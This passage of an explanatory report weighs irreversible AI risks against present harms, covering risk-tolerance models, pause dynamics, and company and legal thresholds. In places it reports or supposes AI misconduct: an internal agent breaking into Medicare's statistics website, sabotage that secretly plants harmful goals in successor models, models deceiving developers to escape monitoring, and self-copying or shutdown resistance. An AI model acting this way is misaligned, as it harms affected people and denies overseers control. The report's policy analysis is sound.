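| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When *γ* is 2, a person's expected future is worth 325 years of present consumption without AI and about 342 with faster growth from AI. The gain is small because a rich person benefits little from becoming richer, so it justifies a risk of no more than 4.9 per cent. Living longer is much more valuable, so halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk to 29 per cent. The model counts future births, but the figures are the same if nobody else is ever born and people discount their own futures by 1 per cent a year.

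These limits assume that people must accept the risk now or give up the benefits for good. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* to include economic growth without advanced AI and the option of pausing to work on safety, and finds that both weaken the case for accepting a high risk. Accepting a 29 per cent risk may be better than never having longer lives, but waiting is better still if a few years of safety work could reduce the risk to 5 per cent.

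### The people who would die during a delay

Delay causes irreversible losses too. About 170,000 people die every day, and AI-driven medicine might have saved some of them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, where a patient who keeps waiting for a better surgeon may die of the illness first.

Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist, without claiming that nothing else matters. He assumes that they have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400. If launching it carries a risk *x* of killing everyone, the launch raises life expectancy as long as

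(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

or *x* is below about 97 per cent. This threshold depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33 per cent. A higher life expectancy also need not make the gamble attractive. At a risk of 96 per cent, the average is higher, but nearly everyone would be giving up the rest of an ordinary life for a small chance of a very long one.

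Delaying the launch is usually also an option. In Bostrom's models, people can wait while safety work reduces the risk, but one in 40 of them dies each year, a rate he chose to match an average of 40 years left to live. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, a year's delay therefore lowers each person's chance of reaching the long life by about 2 percentage points. The delay is worthwhile only if that year's safety work reduces the risk by more than this. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow.

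However, one in 40 is too high for a short delay, because most people alive are not yet old. The 170,000 daily deaths come to about 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of the world's population. At that rate, a year's delay loses about 0.6 percentage points, so the model's launch date is probably too early. The loss is smaller still if AI would prevent only some deaths. If it prevented a tenth of them, a year's delay would mean about 6 million more deaths, the same as the expected deaths from a 0.08 per cent risk of extinction.

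Bostrom's more detailed models often favour developing the technology quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before deploying it, a strategy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers would learn much faster once they could study the finished system, even before deploying it. The pause would have option value because they could launch the system if it passed their tests and wait if it failed.

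But the strategy requires people to keep a very capable system contained while they study it. A system can affect the outside world before its developer releases it, as the internal agent that broke into Medicare's statistics website did. Companies would also have to hold back a finished product when launching it would be most profitable. Bostrom himself warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

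In Bostrom's account, people would choose different dates because those who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch. Some people with much to gain still object. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58, fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. He reads Bostrom's paper as mostly a case for rushing, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. A commenter in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expects people to quote the surgery comparison as general support for acceleration, although the calculation leaves out most of the moral and practical problems.

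Society can also reverse a delay in building AI, but not extinction or permanent disempowerment. Although people who die during the delay lose everything, the survivors can still build the technology later.

### Could a pause become permanent?

That difference disappears if a pause never ends. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that investment drives much of AI's recent progress and depends on momentum. A pause would scare investors away, leaving only the slow improvement of computer chips to move AI forward. On this view, a pause probably means a long "AI winter", and never building superintelligence would be worse than taking a moderate existential risk.

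In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks there is a low risk that a pause in AI development would last an extremely long time. She compares the worry to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. If AI is as useful as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it.

Countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents, which shows that societies can turn away from a useful technology for decades. But countries can return to nuclear power, and investors who lose interest in AI could regain it when chips become cheaper. The nuclear cutbacks are therefore good evidence that a pause in AI development could last longer than planned, but weak evidence that it would be permanent.

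A ban with a powerful enforcer could last longer. Bostrom notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, propose a treaty of unlimited duration, even though they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. To enforce such a treaty, governments would have to monitor computing hardware and perhaps research. The officials responsible might then resist giving up their powers after the danger had passed. *Radical Optionality* describes a similar dilemma for regulation in general, in which governments may lock in bad rules by acting too early or lose the ability to act by waiting too long.

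The danger that a pause will last too long is a much stronger objection for people who care little about the far future than for longtermists. If the chance of restarting is 5 per cent a year, the pause will last 20 years on average. If AI could have prevented every death in that time, the pause would lead to more than a billion avoidable deaths. Someone who counts only present people might compare that with a 15 per cent risk of extinction. For a longtermist, however, 20 years is only 0.002 per cent of a million-year future.

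Governments could reduce that danger by agreeing, before a pause begins, on the conditions for ending it. A fixed expiry date would prevent the pause from continuing by default, but it might end the pause before AI was safe. Making the end depend on safety tests would make better use of what people learn, as long as the tests were neither impossible to pass nor easy to manipulate. Governments could also pay researchers to keep studying existing systems during the pause, so that the knowledge needed to restart was not lost. But keeping those researchers and their computers available would make it easier for a government to break the agreement.

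## How do companies, laws and public debate weigh irreversible risks against present harms?

Companies deciding whether to release a model and legislators drafting laws both need rules that people can apply without estimating the value of the long-term future. Most of the rules they have written use thresholds. A threshold can be based on how large a harm is, how fast it arrives or how long it lasts, and that choice largely determines which harms lead anyone to act.

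### OpenAI's five criteria

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tests its most advanced models for a short list of dangerous abilities. If a model has one of them, OpenAI may not release it without adequate safeguards. An ability goes on the list only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable chain of causes from the ability to severe harm.
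- **Measurable:** tests of the model can track the danger.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** people could not do the same harm, on the same scale or at the same cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm immediately, or would have no feasible way to repair it.

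A harm meets the last criterion if it is either sudden or permanent. A cyberattack that shut hospitals across a continent for only a week could qualify because it was sudden. A slow harm qualifies only if it can't be repaired, and it must still meet the other four criteria.

Gradual disempowerment would probably fail two of these criteria. It could happen without thousands of deaths or any financial loss, since the economy might be growing quickly throughout. Tests of a single model could not measure it, because it depends on how many organisations hand over their decisions to AI.

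OpenAI currently tracks AI abilities related to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-improvement. It includes self-improvement partly because a rapid acceleration in AI's abilities would be hard to follow and "potentially irremediable". It keeps a second list of abilities that it studies but tracks less closely, such as a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and resist shutdown.

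OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework's main list in 2025 because it did not fit the criteria, and now deals with political manipulation through its usage rules. It also argued that many of the dangers of AI persuasion need solutions from society as a whole. That is true, since no company can restore voters' trust in genuine video by itself. But the framework now leaves out one of the clearest examples of a harm that could build up slowly.

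According to Fortune (2025), some safety experts praised the new version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework for its clearer categories and its attention to models that evade safeguards, while others worried about the changes. The blogger thezvi objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework covers only specific dangers that somebody has already named and can measure. This is a particular problem for slow changes, because the first evidence of them may come from employment records or court decisions, not from tests of a model.

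The framework does lead to action when a danger is sudden and easy to identify. In August 2026, OpenAI had early evidence that its Astra model might reach the highest level of cyber ability, and it had just had a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it intended to release, and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in September the company confirmed Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level. OpenAI plans to revise the framework to connect its safeguards across training and release, but this change alone would not extend the framework to slower harms.

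### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The policy gives no number of deaths, so the term could cover a permanent change that kills nobody. Its specific thresholds are narrower. Two are for biological and chemical weapons, one is for misaligned systems in important positions, and one is for automated research.

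The threshold for misaligned systems comes closest to measuring permanence. It applies to AI that could plausibly commit sabotage that "irreversibly" makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. For example, a system that helps to train its successor might secretly give it a harmful goal, creating a lasting danger without hurting anyone at the time.

Anthropic adds that irreversible sabotage would generally go unnoticed. This makes the threshold practical, because engineers can plant sabotage in their own code and check whether their monitoring catches it. But this description is too narrow to cover permanence in general, since people living under an entrenched dictatorship would notice it and still be unable to remove it.

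Anthropic's research threshold mostly measures the speed of AI progress. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic worries that such rapid progress could upset the balance of power between countries. A shift of power from people to AI systems over thirty years would not trigger the threshold. Anthropic addresses less severe harms through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

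Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also covers "severe" harm without defining it numerically. Unlike OpenAI's framework, it includes manipulation, which Google DeepMind (2025) added five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. A model reaches the manipulation threshold if it could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result.

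However, Google DeepMind recommends only moderate protection against theft for such models, partly because of the "lower velocity" of the harm and partly because society can defend itself against manipulation. It recommends stronger protection for models that greatly accelerate AI research, because their theft could weaken society's ability to govern AI, which "may have long-lasting consequences".

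It is reasonable to worry less about a slow harm if people have time to respond. But Google could not recall a stolen model, just as it could not recall one that people had downloaded, so the chance to prevent the theft would have passed in a day even though the harm would be slow.

Competition weakens all three frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not make its models safe enough in time. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

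OpenAI's policy allows it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, provided this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI remains the more careful of the two. Google DeepMind also considers what other companies' models can already do. Each company could be right that its own release adds little danger, while the total danger keeps rising. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe this kind of structural cause. A law that binds every developer could address it better than a voluntary policy.

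### What the laws measure

Company frameworks served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI, but the laws use different thresholds.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk" and to follow it. The law defines that risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

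New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul later brought the law much closer to California's.

Both thresholds are far lower than OpenAI's, but they cover only certain kinds of event. An AI-assisted chemical attack that killed 60 people would meet California's threshold, even though society would recover. But if an AI system used by health insurers wrongly refused treatment and caused three deaths a month across the country, it would kill 360 people in ten years without any single incident meeting the threshold. A gradual transfer of political control to AI systems might never meet it, because it need not kill or injure anyone.

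It makes sense to write a law this way because, after a single incident, a court can ask which model was involved and what its developer knew. If thousands of organisations had each handed over a few decisions to AI, it would be hard to hold any one developer responsible. Election, employment and competition law may be better suited to slow changes, but only if somebody uses them to address those changes.

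The European Union's AI Act covers "systemic risk" from the most capable general-purpose models, including harm to public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, published in 2025, which lists features that help to identify a systemic risk. These features include speed and harm that would be "difficult or impossible to reverse", including lasting changes that people could repair only with extraordinary effort. Neither feature is essential, so a slow change can count.

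Developers who follow the code must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also consider whether there are others, such as threats to democracy or the concentration of power. This is the broadest rule in force, but it covers only risks specific to the most capable models, so it could miss gradual disempowerment, to which many ordinary systems could contribute.

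The AI Act also uses the word "irreversible" in its definition of serious incidents, which include a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. The code gives developers two days to make a first report of such a disruption. Nobody could know within two days that a power grid would never recover, so a developer who waited for proof of irreversibility would miss the deadline.

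European law seems to have changed what OpenAI assesses. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate governance framework to meet legal requirements in California and Europe. As the European code requires, the new framework covers harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework leaves out.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026, and Congress has not passed it. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Regulators would not have to show how many people a system might kill or whether the harm would last. This suits a danger that people could not undo after seeing it, but if the list of traits is too broad,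 the bill would also ban useful systems that pose no such danger. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

| Rule | Size of harm | Speed | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Immediate harm can qualify | Irreparable harm can qualify instead |
| Anthropic | Catastrophic, with no number | AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Sabotage irreversibly raises the odds of catastrophe |
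| Google DeepMind | Severe, with no number | Slow harm is a reason for lighter security | Lasting effects are a reason for stronger security |
| EU code of practice | No number | Helps to identify a systemic risk | Helps to identify a systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | Must be a single incident | No test |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | No test | No test |
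| Proposed federal ban | No test of harm | No test of harm | No test of harm |

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think companies and governments already focus too much on the worst outcomes. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept that a superintelligent AI could cause extinction but consider it very unlikely. They object to making this risk a global priority because lawmaking, research and funding are limited, and they would rather use them to address mass surveillance, disinformation, job losses and biased decisions.

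Richards and colleagues compare extinction from AI to an asteroid strike, which could also end civilisation but receives little money because it is so improbable. The comparison depends on the two risks being similarly probable. Superforecasters' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 per cent, thousands of times higher than Ord's estimate of one in a million per century for asteroids and comets. Someone who trusts neither figure could still agree with Richards and colleagues, but would need more than the asteroid comparison to justify it.

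Richards and colleagues also think that giving priority to existential risk may make it harder to deal with known harms, while work on known harms does not make it harder to prevent extinction. But if attention is limited, a month that legislators spend on deepfakes leaves them less time for engineered viruses. This asymmetry holds only when work on a present harm also reduces the long-run risk.

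The critics who prioritise present harms include mass surveillance and the concentration of power in their list of dangers, and either could help make a tyranny permanent. Their priorities seem to conflict with work on existential risk more than they do because these critics define existential risk as extinction by a rogue superintelligence. If the term includes other permanent losses, some of the work they favour is already work on existential risk, as Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms also implies.

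Swoboda and colleagues draw on several critics' writings to reconstruct the distraction argument, which holds that talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms. In their version, such talk attracts investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. If these effects distract people from present harms, then so does the talk that causes them.

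There is little evidence that fear of extinction from AI drives investment, gives executives their influence over policy, or leads companies to neglect present harms. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear of extinction. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates, usually while playing down the dangers of their products. Companies still respond to present harms that damage their reputation, as Google did in 2024 when it withdrew an image generator that produced historically inaccurate pictures.

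Both sides have ties to organisations with an interest in the debate. The Richards essay has a Google vice president among its four writers, and one of Swoboda's co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for the 2023 pause. These ties make experiments especially useful.

### What the experiments found

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, of the University of Zurich, tested the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They registered their plans in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then reported how worried they were about various dangers.

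People were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which a frightening story about the future makes people forget present problems.

The experiments cannot show what happens to budgets or laws. Someone can be very worried about both bias and extinction, but money a government spends on one is not available for the other. The participants also read only a few headlines, whereas a minister may hear from the same advisers for years. A more direct test would show officials similar material and then ask them to divide a fixed budget between AI dangers. If officials who had read about extinction allocated less money to present harms than other officials did, the material would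 have distracted them from those harms, even if their concern about them had not changed.

There is little evidence about actual funding. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that AI ethics organisations were still receiving money and that public interest in their subjects, measured by Google searches, had held steady or grown. But interest in AI was growing generally at the time, so these organisations might have received more without competition from existential risk. Researchers could estimate the effect by checking whether individual funders that began to support work on existential risk then cut their grants for work on present harms.

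The evidence about legislation is better, at least in California. In 2024, Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it overlooked the dangers of smaller, specialised ones. In 2025, he signed both SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risks, and a law to protect users of companion chatbots, including those who talk about suicide. Concern about catastrophe evidently did not stop the state from acting on present harms. But California passes hundreds of laws a year, so it can more easily address both than the US Congress, where a single AI bill may take up most of the available time.

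### Where the two aims meet and where they compete

Incident reporting helps address both present harms and irreversible risks. A prompt report lets the victim repair the damage, and a series of reports shows whether similar incidents are becoming more frequent or harder to reverse. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach after recording it. A 15-day limit for warning victims would have cut that delay roughly in half.

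California's definition of an incident is too narrow to get the full benefit of reporting. It mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, though it also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially raises catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach hurt nobody, so it would probably count only under the deception provision. A broader definition would produce more reports of minor faults, but it would also reveal trends before anyone died.

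Outside evaluation can also serve both aims. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes independent safety testing, and OpenAI uses outside evaluators when it thinks a model needs deeper testing and suitable evaluators are available. Anthropic requires an outside review if a risk report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. The reviewers then have 30 days to publish their comments. Evaluators with this access could also test a model for bias or its effect on vulnerable users, but they will do so only if a company or regulator asks them to.

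Richards and colleagues support research on detecting when AI systems manipulate people without any engineer intending it, because this would protect people from both today's systems and more capable ones. They also expect wide agreement on keeping autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons.

Other measures help with one aim but hinder the other. Keeping powerful models off the public internet makes them harder for terrorists to use and leaves companies able to withdraw them. But Richards and colleagues point out that limits on open release can make AI less transparent and strengthen monopolies. Monopolies matter for the long run as well, since a company that nobody can compete with may be hard to remove from power. A compromise would be to give approved researchers access to a model without letting them download it.

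The aims can also compete for computers and staff. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased material from training data, which may do little to prevent an AI takeover. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models' activity during training and testing uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity itself. This monitoring looks for break-ins and data theft, so it protects people now and reduces the chance of a later loss of control, but it will not detect biased hiring decisions.

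Safety work on irreversible risks and on present harms may each lose more staff to commercial work than to the other. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. If a company did close such a team, work on present harms would benefit only if the staff moved to it, and they might instead help release the next model sooner.
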